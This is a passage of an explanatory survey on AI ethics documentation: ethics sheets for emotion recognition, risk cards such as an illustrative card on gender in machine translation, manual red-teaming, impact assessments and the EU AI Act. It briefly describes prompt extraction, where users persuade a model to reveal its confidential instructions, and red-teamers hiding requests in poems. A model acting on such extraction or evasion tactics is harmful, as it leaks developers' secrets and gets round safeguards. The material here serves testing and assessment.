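Developers have to decide what the software is supposed to detect. Mohammad says machines can never infer someone's true emotional state. At best they capture what a writer is trying to convey or what a reader perceives, and they often get that wrong too. A passenger who writes "Great, another cancelled train" may be furious or merely tired, and a clerk may read the message as angry in either case. To study what writers are trying to convey, developers can use labels the writers supplied, such as the emotion hashtags people add to their own posts. If the company pays other people to label the complaints, the software will learn how messages come across to those readers. Neither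 method measures what the passenger felt, so the screen should show "reads as angry" rather than "passenger is angry". A manager who sees the second version could reasonably start keeping records of passengers' tempers.

A second decision is which theory of emotion to use. Developers have often relied on psychologist Paul Ekman's *basic emotions theory*, which holds that a few emotions, such as joy, sadness and fear, are universal and show in similar facial expressions. Mohammad attributes its popularity partly to the fact that human labelling is expensive and a short list of emotions keeps it manageable. However, researchers have discredited or cast doubt on many of the theory's tenets, including the fixed link between emotions and faces. An alternative is to rate each text on three scales: *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant), *arousal* (how active or sluggish) and *dominance* (how far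 the person is in control). For predicting behaviour or health, Mohammad suggests either this approach or a newer theory in which the brain constructs emotions from experience and bodily signals. Categories such as guilt and pride remain reasonable for studying language, because people use those words about themselves. In the railway example, an angry passenger and a dejected one would both score low on valence but differ in arousal. If the company wants to tell them apart, its labellers need to rate messages on the scales or use a list of categories that includes both emotions.

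The company must also choose between judging individual passengers and measuring trends. Software usually has very little data about any one person, so it relies on patterns from other people and may attribute the majority's habits to someone who does not share them. Mohammad considers statistical estimates more reliable when they draw on large amounts of relevant data. The railway could therefore store a monthly figure for each route instead of a score for each passenger, and have less personal information to protect. But if the software consistently makes errors on a regional dialect, the figure for a route through that region will be wrong no matter how many messages it averages. Conclusions about a group can also harm its members without identifying any of them, a problem Mohammad discusses as group privacy.

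Labels raise a further problem when labellers disagree. Suppose six of ten labellers call a passenger's complaint neutral and four call it angry. Under the usual majority rule, the software is trained to treat the message as neutral. If the four grew up with the passenger's dialect and the six did not, the company has discarded the better reading. Keeping every label does not fully solve the problem, since some will be mistakes, some malicious, and some will reflect the labellers' own racism or sexism. Mohammad recommends releasing the original labels alongside any combined ones, looking for statistical methods that keep several suitable labels while discarding noise, and admitting what majority voting leaves out. It is still difficult to tell a rare but valid opinion from an error. The company will also need to budget for more labellers, from more places, and for some record of who they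 are.

The last step is to test for two kinds of unequal treatment. Software may be less accurate on messages written *by* members of a group, or it may rate messages *about* a group as angrier or more emotional. Blodgett and colleagues found researchers using "racial bias" for both. The first test requires the railway to know something about who wrote each message, which is sensitive information. Mohammad warns against guessing race or gender from names or style, because the guesses can misgender people and reinforce stereotypes, and suggests that it is sometimes better to divide the data by something other than social group. The second test requires no information about the writers, because testers can change the group mentioned in a sentence and see whether the score changes.

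Some considerations conflict. Earlier messages from the same passenger would help the software recognise sarcasm, but the company would have to keep and analyse them. Mohammad leaves that balance to whoever deploys the system. The advice is firmer on other points. For example, one of the 57 recommendations at the end of the sheet is not to use emotion recognition for fully automated decisions.

### Several sheets for one task, and nobody in charge

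Mohammad does not want any task to have a single official sheet. A small team will miss perspectives. A large community effort is hard to organise and tends to keep only ideas that everyone accepts and that do not threaten powerful people. Several sheets by different groups can preserve disagreement. Their scopes may overlap. For example, one could cover emotion recognition in general and another opinions in book reviews. Mohammad also suggests separate versions for developers and for the public, who need to know how a system could affect them and how to object.

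This is a sensible safeguard, but a developer with two conflicting sheets can follow the more convenient one, and a regulator cannot easily require compliance with either. Mohammad also hopes that sheets will move researchers "towards consensus and standards", which is hard to reconcile with wanting dissent to continue indefinitely.

Nobody has a duty to keep a sheet current. Mohammad wants authors to revise their sheets periodically, or others to write new ones, as technology and social values change. Researchers who introduce a new task should publish a sheet at the same time. Older sheets would remain as a record of what people once thought important. The emotion sheet, labelled version 1.0, already shows why revision matters. The dominant method it describes is to train a large language model further on a small set of texts that people have labelled with emotions. A developer can now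 ask a general chatbot which emotion a message expresses. The sheet's advice about labels still applies to test examples, but the developer may be unable to find out who labelled the chatbot's training data.

Even a current sheet can't contain the facts of a particular deployment. Mohammad notes that the recommendations do not suit every context, that following them does not guarantee ethical results, and that particular deployments require further steps. Suppose the railway's staff answer the angriest messages first. A wheelchair user who politely reports a broken lift then waits behind people complaining angrily about the coffee. The software has scored every message correctly, so a more accurate version would produce the same order. The template has an entry for harms that occur when a system works as designed, so a careful reader would know to look for this kind of harm, but finding it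 takes someone who knows how the company uses the scores.

### Later sheets and their use

A later sheet, *The Sentiment Problem* (Venkit, Srinath and colleagues, 2023), covers some of the same topics. It examined 189 papers on sentiment analysis, in which software typically rates a text as positive, negative or neutral. Fewer than 5% of the papers tried to define sentiment. Of the 60 papers on applications, 31 explained their framework and two defined sentiment. Health and medicine was the most common area of application, although the technique grew out of work on stock market message boards and product reviews. A doctor who takes a "negative" rating as a sign of a patient's distress may be using software designed to detect whether someone liked a film.

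The team also tried a few sentences on TextBlob, a freely available sentiment tool. It gave "I am a tall person" a score of 0.00, "I am a black person" −0.16 and "I am a blind person" −0.50. None of these sentences expresses an opinion or an obvious feeling, so it is hard to say what the −0.50 measures. The scores illustrate the problem with leaving sentiment undefined, though a handful of sentences cannot show how often such scores affect anyone.

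Venkit and colleagues call their remedy an ethics sheet, but it differs considerably from Mohammad's. It has ten questions, which they compare to a nutrition label. Developers state how they define sentiment, who should use the system and for what, whether the data and algorithm are public, whether they tested for bias, and whether they consulted experts from other fields. Several questions are in the past tense, so developers can answer them fully only after doing the work. The sheet therefore has two problems that Mohammad wanted to avoid, because developers describe their own system and do so late. But buyers can learn about the specific system on offer, which they could not do from a survey of the task.

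Others have also come to treat ethics sheets as questionnaires. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide for researchers who work with large language models, recommends them at the start of a project and describes them as "sets of questions to ask and answer". Questions are quicker to use than a long article, but a newcomer asked "How can the automated system be abused?" may not know much about the possibilities without the survey behind the question. Ungless and colleagues caution that adopting a ready-made toolkit solves nothing unless people reflect on what they are doing.

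Researchers have written about the ethics of other single tasks, including text simplification and machine translation, without calling the result an ethics sheet. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) makes an argument similar to Mohammad's, that translation software needs its own ethics, separate from general AI ethics, though each should inform the other. Translation scholars disagree about what a translator owes to whom. Some hold that the translator must reproduce the original's precise meaning and form at all costs, while others put different values first. A developer deciding whether software should soften an insult in a business letter will find that debate more useful than a general principle of accuracy.

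There is little evidence that ethics sheets have influenced anyone's work. *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023), on a competition in sentiment analysis for African languages, refers readers to Mohammad's work for a fuller discussion of ethics. It advises against using the technology on individual texts to make important decisions about a person and, like the emotion sheet, favours using it to study broad trends. But Mohammad helped organise the competition, so this is weak evidence that the idea has spread. Ungless and colleagues' recommendation is more independent, but it shows only that they consider the sheets useful. Mohammad predicts that a sheet will help developers who want to act responsibly do so faster. A researcher could test this by giving the emotion sheet to half of a group of development teams and checking whether they choose different labels, store fewer individual scores or abandon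 more projects than the other half.

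## Risk cards: documenting one risk and the conditions for harm

A *risk card* is much shorter than an ethics sheet and describes one thing that can go wrong with a language model, such as bad medical advice. Derczynski and six colleagues, including Mohammad, who proposed ethics sheets, chose to document single risks because they found taxonomies "too broad" and model-level documents "too narrow" for assessing one deployment. An assessor can use the same card for a pharmacy's chatbot and a hospital's, even if they run on different models.

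The team expects many kinds of people to share the cards. An auditor could work through them before a company buys a model, and members of the public could use them to challenge a developer's assumptions. To keep the cards general, the team advises writers not to name the model that produced a sample output. Models change quickly, so the sample soon stops being typical. Naming the model next to a working prompt would also help anyone who wanted to produce harmful text.

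### What goes on a card

Each card has a title, a short description of the risk, and the risk's place in existing taxonomies. The writer then records who can be harmed and how, gives references that demonstrate the harm, and states what has to happen before anyone is harmed. The card also includes a sample prompt with a real output to illustrate the problem, and space for notes.

To record who can be harmed, the writer chooses from five kinds of actor. *Model providers* may lose their reputation or face legal action. *Developers* may have to read disturbing material at work, or store it on hardware they are responsible for. *Consumers* read the text, either directly from the model or elsewhere, such as in a screenshot on social media. *Publishers* share it. *External groups* are the people the text is about. Derczynski and colleagues consider them particularly vulnerable, because they have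 no say in what the model writes about them and may not know the text exists.

Five of the six types of harm are the themes that Shelby and colleagues identified, from representational harm to social system harm. The sixth, *legal harm*, covers text that is illegal to produce or possess in some jurisdictions, such as blasphemy. It is included because the list of actors includes companies and publishers, who can break the law through what a model writes. The card's writer notes each relevant pair of actor and harm, so a card might list legal harm for publishers and representational harm for an external group.

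The "Actions required for harm" field, which records the conditions for harm, does the most to distinguish a risk card from a taxonomy entry. Some text, such as a graphic description of violence, can hurt people as soon as they read it, while other text is harmless until someone uses it in a particular way. For example, a thousand invented comments in favour of a new motorway deceive no one until a lobbyist posts them online as the views of local residents.

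Writers may produce several cards on the same subject, because one card may not represent everyone's view of a harm. Deployments also differ in the detail they need, so some need a card for hate speech in general while others need one for misogyny. Later writers can update a card or mark it as obsolete.

### A card for gender in translation

Derczynski and colleagues use a translation web app to illustrate the start of an assessment. Their published list of risks has no entry about translation, but such apps have a well-documented problem with gender.

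English often leaves a person's gender open where other languages require a choice. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) give the example "I am happy", which in Italian is "Io sono contenta" for a woman and "Io sono contento" for a man. They had two models translate English sentences into Italian and found that the models overused masculine forms and used feminine ones inconsistently. One Italian translation in their guidelines addresses the same person as a woman in the first half of the sentence and as a man in the second.

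The problem also occurs in languages other than English. Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns are neutral. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) prepared 1,827 Basque sentences that mention occupations without indicating gender, and had a range of systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate them into Spanish and French. The systems systematically favored masculine forms.

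Those results establish a hazard. To find out whether it harms anyone, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues asked 88 people in *What the Harm?* (2024) to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators and 14 were high-school students. One person corrected each sentence so that it described a woman, and another corrected it so that it described a man. For a set of 250 sentences, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes on average and the masculine versions 1 hour 8 minutes. Participants had to change 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine, but only 64 to make them masculine.

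The extra work also costs money. If a translator charges by the amount of editing, Savoldi and colleagues estimate that a customer would pay €202.63 for the feminine versions of their Italian texts and €177.30 for the masculine ones. If the translator charges a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator isn't paid for the additional work.

The card below is an illustration and does not come from the published set. Derczynski and colleagues gave codes beginning with W to the categories from Weidinger and colleagues, and codes beginning with S to those from Shelby and colleagues.

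| Field | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Title | Unrequested gender in translation |
| Description | The source text leaves a person's gender open, the target language requires one, and the app supplies it, usually the masculine. |
| Categorisation | W1.2 exclusionary norms; W1.4 lower performance for some languages and social groups; S1.5 denying people the opportunity to self-identify; S3.2 increased labour |
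| Harm types | Consumer: quality of service (time spent on corrections). Consumer: allocative (higher price or unpaid work). External group: representational (women described as men). |
| Harm references | Savoldi and colleagues for time and cost; Murillo and colleagues and Rescigno and colleagues for the preference for masculine forms |
| Actions required for harm | The text is about a real person. The app shows one version without a notice. The gender is wrong for that person. Someone has to correct the text, or uses it uncorrected. |
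| Sample prompt and output | A woman enters "I am happy" for translation into Italian. Output: "Io sono contento". |
| Notes | Men can be affected too, for example if the app makes a male nurse an "infermiera". The cost figures cover only masculine and feminine forms, so they say nothing about people who use neither. Replace the sample, which is constructed, with a recorded output. |

The five kinds of actor fit slightly awkwardly here. A woman who translates her own biography belongs in three categories at once, because she reads the text, publishes it and is the person it describes. A freelance translator she pays to correct it has no obvious category, and is listed on the card as a consumer only because translators have to read the output.

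### How the conditions separate harmful uses from harmless ones

The output "Io sono contento" is the same for every user, and in many uses it does no harm. If the user is a man, the masculine ending happens to be correct. If a student wants an example of an Italian adjective, the sentence doesn't describe anyone. Someone who pastes in a stranger's restaurant review to find out whether the food is good will probably never notice the adjective's ending, and nobody will act on it.

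A woman applying for a job in Milan might translate her covering letter into Italian and get a version that repeatedly describes her as a man. If she reads Italian well, she loses time correcting it; otherwise, she sends it to the employer with the errors. Both outcomes meet the conditions on the card, but only the first resembles what the study by Savoldi and colleagues measured, because its participants knew the target language and the gender they had to produce. Savoldi and colleagues point out that less proficient users may miss the errors, and expect the effect on those users to be larger.

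Writing the conditions also means deciding what the card covers, which here is only source texts that leave gender open. In one of the Italian experiments, the English sentences indicated gender, for instance with "she", and the feminine versions still took 36% longer to correct. In another, where the English was ambiguous, they took 178% longer. A writer could widen the card to include both, or start a second card for cases where the source indicates gender but the app gets it wrong. A second card seems better, because mistranslating "she" is a plain error, whereas "I am happy" doesn't give the app enough information to get the gender right every time.

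Whether users see only one translation, which is one of the conditions for harm, depends on the product. According to Google's help page, Google Translate can give both a feminine and a masculine translation of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. An assessor who tested only "nurse" and saw two translations would conclude that the condition never applies. They would need to paste in a whole covering letter to find out what happens to the people most likely to be harmed.

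Derczynski and colleagues ask writers to keep the conditions as generic as possible and to avoid naming technologies, so that people can compare many applications. The illustrative card can include a general condition for harm, such as an app showing one version without a notice, but the assessment report has to record whether a particular app does so for a covering letter in Italian.

### Codes that do not fit

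A card's codes are meant to help people find it. The writer has to place the risk in existing taxonomies, naming every category that captures something essential about it or stating that none does. Derczynski and colleagues' paper includes two finished cards, and the codes on both are questionable.

The first card, on hate speech, has the code S1.1 from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, which the paper's list of codes defines as stereotyping. In the accompanying text, the team describes the category as 1.2, demeaning social groups. The mismatch is probably a slip. However, the card's sample output claims that Black people don't try hard enough, which both stereotypes and demeans them, so by the team's own rule the card should have both codes.

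The other card covers *prompt extraction*, in which a user persuades a model to reveal the confidential instructions its developer gave it. The card and the text both classify this risk as W2.2, compromising privacy by correctly inferring private information. But a model that reveals its instructions is copying out something it was given, not inferring something it was never told, such as a person's sexual orientation from their posts. W2.1, leaking private information, and W2.3, leaking or inferring sensitive information, both seem closer. The second code, S5.1, puts the risk under harms to society, although the only victims on the card are the developer and the provider.

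This looks more like a forced fit than a slip. Both taxonomies deal mainly with harm to people and society, and neither has a category for a company losing its trade secrets. The team could have stated that no category fits, an option it had itself provided. The illustrative translation card has a milder form of the same problem. It needs four codes, and the codes alone don't show that the card is about grammar.

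The damage from a wrong code depends on how people search for cards. Derczynski and colleagues suggest filtering them by high-level category. S1.1 and S1.2 are both representational harms, so an auditor who filtered that way would find the hate-speech card under either code, but one who searched specifically for "demeaning social groups" would miss it.

The harm types on the two cards are a bigger obstacle. The team argues that a fixed list of actors and harms makes relevant cards easier to find, but its own examples use "psychological", "social" and "financial" harm. None of these matches the name of any of the six types, although "social" is close to one. Someone who filtered the cards for representational harm, which hate speech surely causes, would not find the hate speech card.

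### Carrying out an assessment

Assessors start by describing the application, the exact model and version, its settings, and the interface they will test it through. For the translation app, they would write down which languages it offers and whether they will use the web page or send text to the model directly. The choice of interface matters because a notice about gender might appear only on the web page.

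They then choose the relevant cards by asking who will use the app, what those users expect, what they will enter, what they will do with the output, and who is liable if something goes wrong. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework (2025)* also starts from the idea that a model's use determines which risks matter. Some cards mean different things for different uses. A chatbot for bank customers should presumably never swear, but a translation app has to when it translates a novel full of swearing. The profanity card applies to the translation app only where the app adds a swear word that isn't in the original.

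Choosing from existing cards can also give false reassurance. The closest entries on the published list are "negative stereotypes" and "non-representativity", and an assessor could test the app for insulting generalisations about women without checking adjective endings. As with a general taxonomy, someone has to check what is missing from the set.

The team next decides who will do the testing. Derczynski and colleagues want assessors who know the subject, and they consider members of a group the best experts on which stereotypes harm it. They also want the assessors' backgrounds recorded, and the assessors to be as independent as possible from the company that provides the model. For the gender card, the team would need people who read Italian well, preferably including women who have had to correct translations of their own CVs.

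The assessors take one card at a time, agree how long to spend on it, and try to provoke the behaviour. They treat the sample prompt only as a starting point. They can rephrase it, change the model's settings, repeat it to see how much the answer varies, or hide the request in a poem. Someone testing a translation model might try a one-line greeting, a full CV and a letter in which "she" appears only in the last sentence.

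The assessors record every prompt, including those that caused no problem, and the number of tests. Otherwise, a reader could not tell an app that got the gender wrong in 8 of 10 letters from one that got it wrong in 8 of 800. Finally, the assessors compile a report and add their findings to the shared set, either as new examples on an existing card or as a new card.

### Why people should do the probing

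In most tests of language models, one program sends thousands of prompts and another scores the answers. Derczynski and colleagues prefer people to do both jobs, partly because programs that detect harmful text always miss some of it and flag some harmless text. These programs also depend on their makers' often undocumented idea of what counts as "toxic", and they work best in languages with plenty of data. They also go out of date. Some services treated every message containing "toot" as profane, which people noticed when they applied the services to Mastodon, a social network whose users called their posts toots.

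Their last reason is that people who read a model's answers get better at recognising what is wrong with them, while people who see only a score do not. A program will also keep producing a score after its test data has become useless, so nobody may notice that the assessment has failed.

The drawback is that results become hard to repeat and compare. Suppose one assessor gets the wrong gender in 30 of 40 attempts with one app, and another gets it in 10 of 40 with a rival app. The rival may be better, or the second assessor may have typed shorter sentences, and a company choosing between the apps cannot tell which. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI (2024)* found this difficulty throughout *red-teaming*, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail. Procedures varied widely, their scope was undefined, and there was no standard way to report results. *Organization Matters (2025)*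 also notes that manual testers cannot cover every topic, and that they have to understand both the subject and how to draw unexpected behaviour out of a model.

Risk cards reduce this problem but do not remove it. Two teams with the same card share a definition of the risk, and if both keep full records, each can rerun the other's prompts. But Derczynski and colleagues leave the choice of prompts open. They are "intentionally underspecific" about tactics because they do not want to restrict what assessors try, which helps assessors discover problems but makes the results a poor basis for ranking products. They also acknowledge that manual work may be too expensive for small organisations, and that reading harmful text for hours is hard on the people who do it.

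A sensible compromise is to probe by hand first and count afterwards. *Comparison requires valid measurement (2026)* cites the AI company Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests. With the translation apps, an assessor might find by hand that an app offers two versions of a word but only one version of a whole letter. The team could then write 200 letters, run them through both apps and compare the totals.

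Even so, a number that is easy to repeat may not measure the harm. Savoldi and colleagues compared their participants' extra work with a standard automatic score for gender bias in translation, which measures how much closer the output is to a masculine reference translation than to a feminine one. The score correlated only weakly with the amount of editing (−0.19) and with time (−0.18), where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. A team that counted errors in 200 letters would still need to ask some users how long the corrections took.

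### Evidence of harm and the risks it excludes

Each card needs either a credible citation or a clear example scenario that shows how the risk causes harm. Derczynski and colleagues encourage peer-reviewed evidence but don't require it, so that people can add risks that nobody has documented yet. However, they also advise that a card may be unnecessary without clear evidence of harm, and for their own starter set they skipped risks that other researchers had mentioned without substantiating them.

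A rule of this kind makes sense because anyone can imagine a way for a language model to cause harm, and an assessor with a week to test an app does not want to read 500 cards based on guesses. But evidence of harm often arrives long after evidence of the hazard, as it did for gender in translation. When Savoldi and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing research in April 2024, they found 105 papers on gender and translation. Only 24 involved people in assessing bias, and in 18 of those the people mostly evaluated the output. The team believed its own experiment was the first to measure the effect on users in this way. Someone writing the translation card in early 2023 could have cited dozens of measurements of masculine forms but would have had to invent a scenario to show the harm, so the stricter version of the rule might have excluded the card.

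The rule therefore favours harms researchers have already studied, and is likely to disadvantage people whose complaints nobody has collected. The version that accepts a realistic scenario is better, provided the card states which kind of evidence it has.

The starter set does not follow the strict version consistently either. The team compiled the underlying list of 72 risks mostly from thirteen earlier works. Two of the risks, "demands for sexual information" and "false/unproven claims about people", have no source. One reference on the prompt-extraction card describes an incident in which, as the team notes, nothing of value leaked. The incident shows that users can extract a prompt, but not that doing so harmed anyone.

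Evidence of harm also doesn't show how to prevent it, and the team warns that documenting a risk is no substitute for reducing it. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that there is no simple technical solution. But *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that further training, such as training a model to follow instructions, reduced its tendency to assume that people are men. The conditions on the card suggest an easier measure, which is to change the app instead of the model. An app that shows both versions, or asks the user which one to use, no longer meets the condition of showing one version without a notice, even if the model is as biased as before.

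### The card set since 2023

The plan for keeping the cards current depends on volunteers. Derczynski put the set online under the account name leondz (2022), as *Language Model Risk Cards*, and the team gave up its rights over the cards so that anyone could change them. It recognised that the set would grow only if enough people took an interest. By March 2025, 30 people had bookmarked the collection and eight had made their own copies, but the last change was from May 2024. These figures do not suggest a busy community adding new risks, though people may use the cards privately without leaving a trace. The sample outputs in the starter set come from models available between October 2022 and January 2023, and the cards are in English.

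Some of the cards are still used in a form that the team had argued against. By July 2026, garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, included automatic tests based on eight of the cards, including those on bullying, slurs and unscientific medicine. The eight tests use 27 fixed prompts in total, and software scores the answers. Six of the tests run by default. Anyone can run the same scan on two models and compare the results, which is difficult when people probe the models by hand.

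The coverage is thin, though. Garak's documentation warns that not every test will be relevant to every system, and invites people to contribute more prompts. The test for unscientific medicine has a single prompt, about the benefits of vaginal steaming. A model could recommend colon cleansing and homeopathy, the examples given in the original list of risks, and still pass.

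## Responsible-AI guidelines and impact assessments for a stated use

A risk card about gender in translation can describe how an app could harm a woman applying for a job in Milan, but it does not make anyone responsible for fixing the app. A *responsible-AI guideline* is an instruction that the people who build or deploy a system can carry out and check, such as "Show both versions when the source text leaves gender open." Teams usually also need an *impact assessment* of the stated use, because they cannot follow an instruction to reduce harm until they know whom the system might harm and how.

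### How one team compiled 22 guidelines

Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *RAI Guidelines*, saw two faults in existing guidelines. Few had any connection to regulation, and most suited one kind of reader, usually an engineer. The team, most of them at the research company Nokia Bell Labs, compiled a new set in four steps:

1. They took 17 well-known papers on subjects such as fairness, explanation and environmental cost, and noted the practices each one recommended. They did not search the literature systematically.
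2. They turned these practices into 16 short instructions and merged duplicates. Each instruction states what to do but not how. For example, warnings about biased data in four papers became one instruction to report what a dataset contains.
3. They revised the list eleven times. They interviewed AI researchers and developers about their current projects, and held eight one-hour panels where experts on standards compared the list with eight international standards. The panels added six instructions.
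4. They simplified the wording, gave an example for each instruction, and sorted the final 22 by theme, stage of the project and job.

The paper's introduction lists ten interviewees and four standards experts for the third step, but its description of the method lists five and two. The six instructions from the panels include getting an ethics committee's approval, recording changes at every update, and shutting a system down safely. The research papers had apparently focused less on what happens to a system after its developers finish it.

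| Guideline (shortened) | Example that comes with it | Articles of the draft AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the intended uses with the relevant parties | Establish where and under what conditions people will use the system | 6, 9 |
| 5. Plan how to reduce the harms of each intended use | Choose training data so that every group appears in it | 9, 67 |
| 8. Report test results for different groups | Compare wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by age, gender or ethnicity | 10, 13 |
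| 13. Shut the system down safely | Delete its data or restrict access to them | 9 |
| 21. Ensure team diversity | Consider gender, personality and ways of thinking | 69 |

Two members of the team produced the last column by reading all 85 articles of the European Union's 2021 draft AI Act and matching them to the guidelines. The draft's Article 9, for example, required a system for managing risk throughout a high-risk product's life, which fits guidelines 1 and 5 well. Other matches are much looser. Article 69 only encouraged companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, so a manager who saw it listed beside guideline 21 might wrongly conclude that the law requires a diverse team. The final Act also numbers some articles differently, so a company would have to redo the matching before relying on it.

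Constantinides and colleagues then built the guidelines into a web tool that puts each one on a digital card. For each guideline, users answer whether their project already follows it and, if not, whether it should. Fourteen AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers from one large technology company tried both the tool and a web page containing Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, spending up to 20 minutes on each with their own projects in mind. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave the guidelines 66 out of 100 and the checklist 44, compared with about 68 for an average product. Twelve of the 14 found the guidelines useful for raising awareness. Ten considered them in line with regulation, after reading extracts and summaries that the study team supplied.

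The 22-point gap may owe more to design than to the guidelines, because participants compared an interactive tool with a plain web page. The paper's subtitle describes the guidelines as usable by people in non-technical roles, but all 14 participants had experience in AI, 13 had doctorates, and even the designers among them gave machine learning or computer vision as their expertise. Nobody from a legal or sales department took part. The team acknowledges that the study measured ease of use, not effectiveness. To find out whether the guidelines prevent harm, researchers would have to follow projects with and without them for a long time.

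### An impact assessment for hospital beds

Guideline 1 is short but could take weeks to follow. Microsoft (2022) published the guide its own teams use for this work, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide*. Its example is an imaginary team whose system predicts how long patients will stay in hospital from their medical history, the type of surgery and one hospital's past records.

The team begins by listing every use it can think of, however outlandish. An *intended use* states who will use the system, for what and where, and the team must design and test for it. This system has two intended uses. Staff allocate beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing, and administrators schedule nurses' shifts. The team also foresees that insurers could refuse to pay for stays longer than predicted, and that staff could turn patients away when the system predicts a full ward. It classes both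 as *unsupported uses*, which it has not designed or tested for. Hacking the system to change nurses' shifts would be *misuse*. The team then repeats the main questions for each intended use, because a wrong prediction harms different people when administrators use it to schedule shifts than when staff use it to allocate beds.

For bed allocation, the team next has to show *fitness for purpose* by giving evidence that the system solves the problem better than the alternatives. Microsoft also wants teams to write down what the output should represent and where it falls short. One of its examples of a poor match is software that treats a smile as happiness. The hospital system has a similar weakness because its records show when patients left, not necessarily when they recovered.

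The guide's prompts help teams identify *stakeholders*, the people with an interest in the system or affected by it, from end users to bystanders and regulators. One member of the imaginary team suggests that patients are the end users, but a colleague objects that staff operate the system and patients are the people it makes predictions about. The team also separates emergency patients from those with scheduled operations. Predictions are likely to be worse for emergency patients because their injuries vary more and their medical history may be missing. The staff using those predictions may also be under more stress.

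The team then lists benefits and harms for each stakeholder. A patient with a scheduled operation can arrange childcare if they know how long they will be away. But if the system allocates beds without a person's approval, or if staff misunderstand its predictions, the patient may lose the bed before recovering. Microsoft provides prompts for harms because it expects teams to find harms harder to identify than benefits. Teams can also write scenarios to find harms that the prompts miss.

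The guide has three fairness goals, which correspond roughly to quality-of-service, allocative and representational harm. The team notices that low-income patients may have gone home early because they could not afford to stay. The system could learn from their records to predict short stays for similar patients, even very ill ones, and so reduce their access to beds. The team treats this as an allocative harm. It plans to compare predictions and bed allocation for low-income patients with those for other patients, and to reconsider the design if it finds a disparity.

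The choice of goal matters more than the guide makes clear. Suppose a patient needed five days to recover but left after three because of the cost. A system that predicts three days for that patient is accurate by the hospital's records. If the team had treated this as a quality-of-service problem and compared accuracy between groups, it could have found no gap. Comparing the predictions themselves would show that low-income patients get shorter predicted stays, but not whether they need longer ones. To find that out, the hospital would have to ask doctors when each patient was fit to leave, or check how many had to come back.

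### What a card and a playbook add

A completed assessment of this kind is long, and the patient whose bed is at stake will probably never read it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary that the public could understand. In three focus groups, a total of 12 developers, compliance experts and members of the public wrote down what such a card should contain and sketched their own versions.

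The resulting card describes the use, its benefits and its risks. It lists the measures against each risk beside it, with a row of boxes showing who remains exposed despite them. The card also separates data the system needs from data it could do without, and gives the company's registered address and a way to report problems. Microsoft's guide covers benefits and harms in more depth, but it is meant for the team and its reviewers, so it doesn't include anything like a notice telling patients where to complain.

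To test the card, Bogucka and colleagues recruited 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person read a card about one supermarket system and a full report about another. One system let customers pay by facial recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

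| Participants | Email rating, report | Email rating, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card, by a wide margin. However, emails got the top rating for a clear recommendation and varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and countermeasures, which are also the card's headings. The ratings do not show whether readers reached a sound decision or would have noticed a serious risk missing from the card. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and the researchers do not consider it a replacement for a full report.

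Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* for developers and researchers. They spent 16 months on it, drawing on more than 100 publications and a brainstorming session with 18 experts. The playbook covers six stages of a project, from formulating the problem to monitoring the finished system. Each stage has a checklist of questions, illustrated with cases tagged by type of harm, such as representational or allocative.

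Its most distinctive questions come in the first stage, before the team has built anything. Developers ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and whether the system could harm people even if it works. They look for earlier attempts in the same field that failed or treated people unfairly, and write down what their project does differently. They also list what they lose by turning a goal into something a machine can predict. For the hospital, "well enough to go home" becomes "days until discharge". Writing down that difference would bring the team much closer to finding the problem with low-income patients.

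In one case, researchers trained a model to predict prison sentences but had no plans to deploy it. Smith and colleagues argue that others could start using such a model to advise judges, and they consider it best practice to abandon a task with such foreseeable harm. But the playbook has no general rule for which consequences should stop a project, so two teams could list the same harms and make opposite decisions.

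### Why the law often works by use

Facial recognition can unlock a phone, admit staff to an office or help the police look for a suspect in a crowd. A law that applied the same rules to all three would be too strict for the phone or too lenient for the police, because a mistake may delay one person by a few seconds and put another in a cell for a night. As Bogucka and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the impact of a specific use, which can be described by its purpose, the technical capability, the field, the organisation deploying the system and the people subject to it.

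EUR-Lex, the Union's official legal database, lists the Act as in force. Annex III of the Act names *high-risk* uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and welfare benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list of high-risk uses includes software that screens job applications but not ordinary dictation apps. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

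Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system or puts its name on it. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks that intended use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures against these risks, test the system, and repeat the process as evidence comes in after the sale.

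Article 27 applies to certain *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. Before first using it, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that records:

- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- who will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

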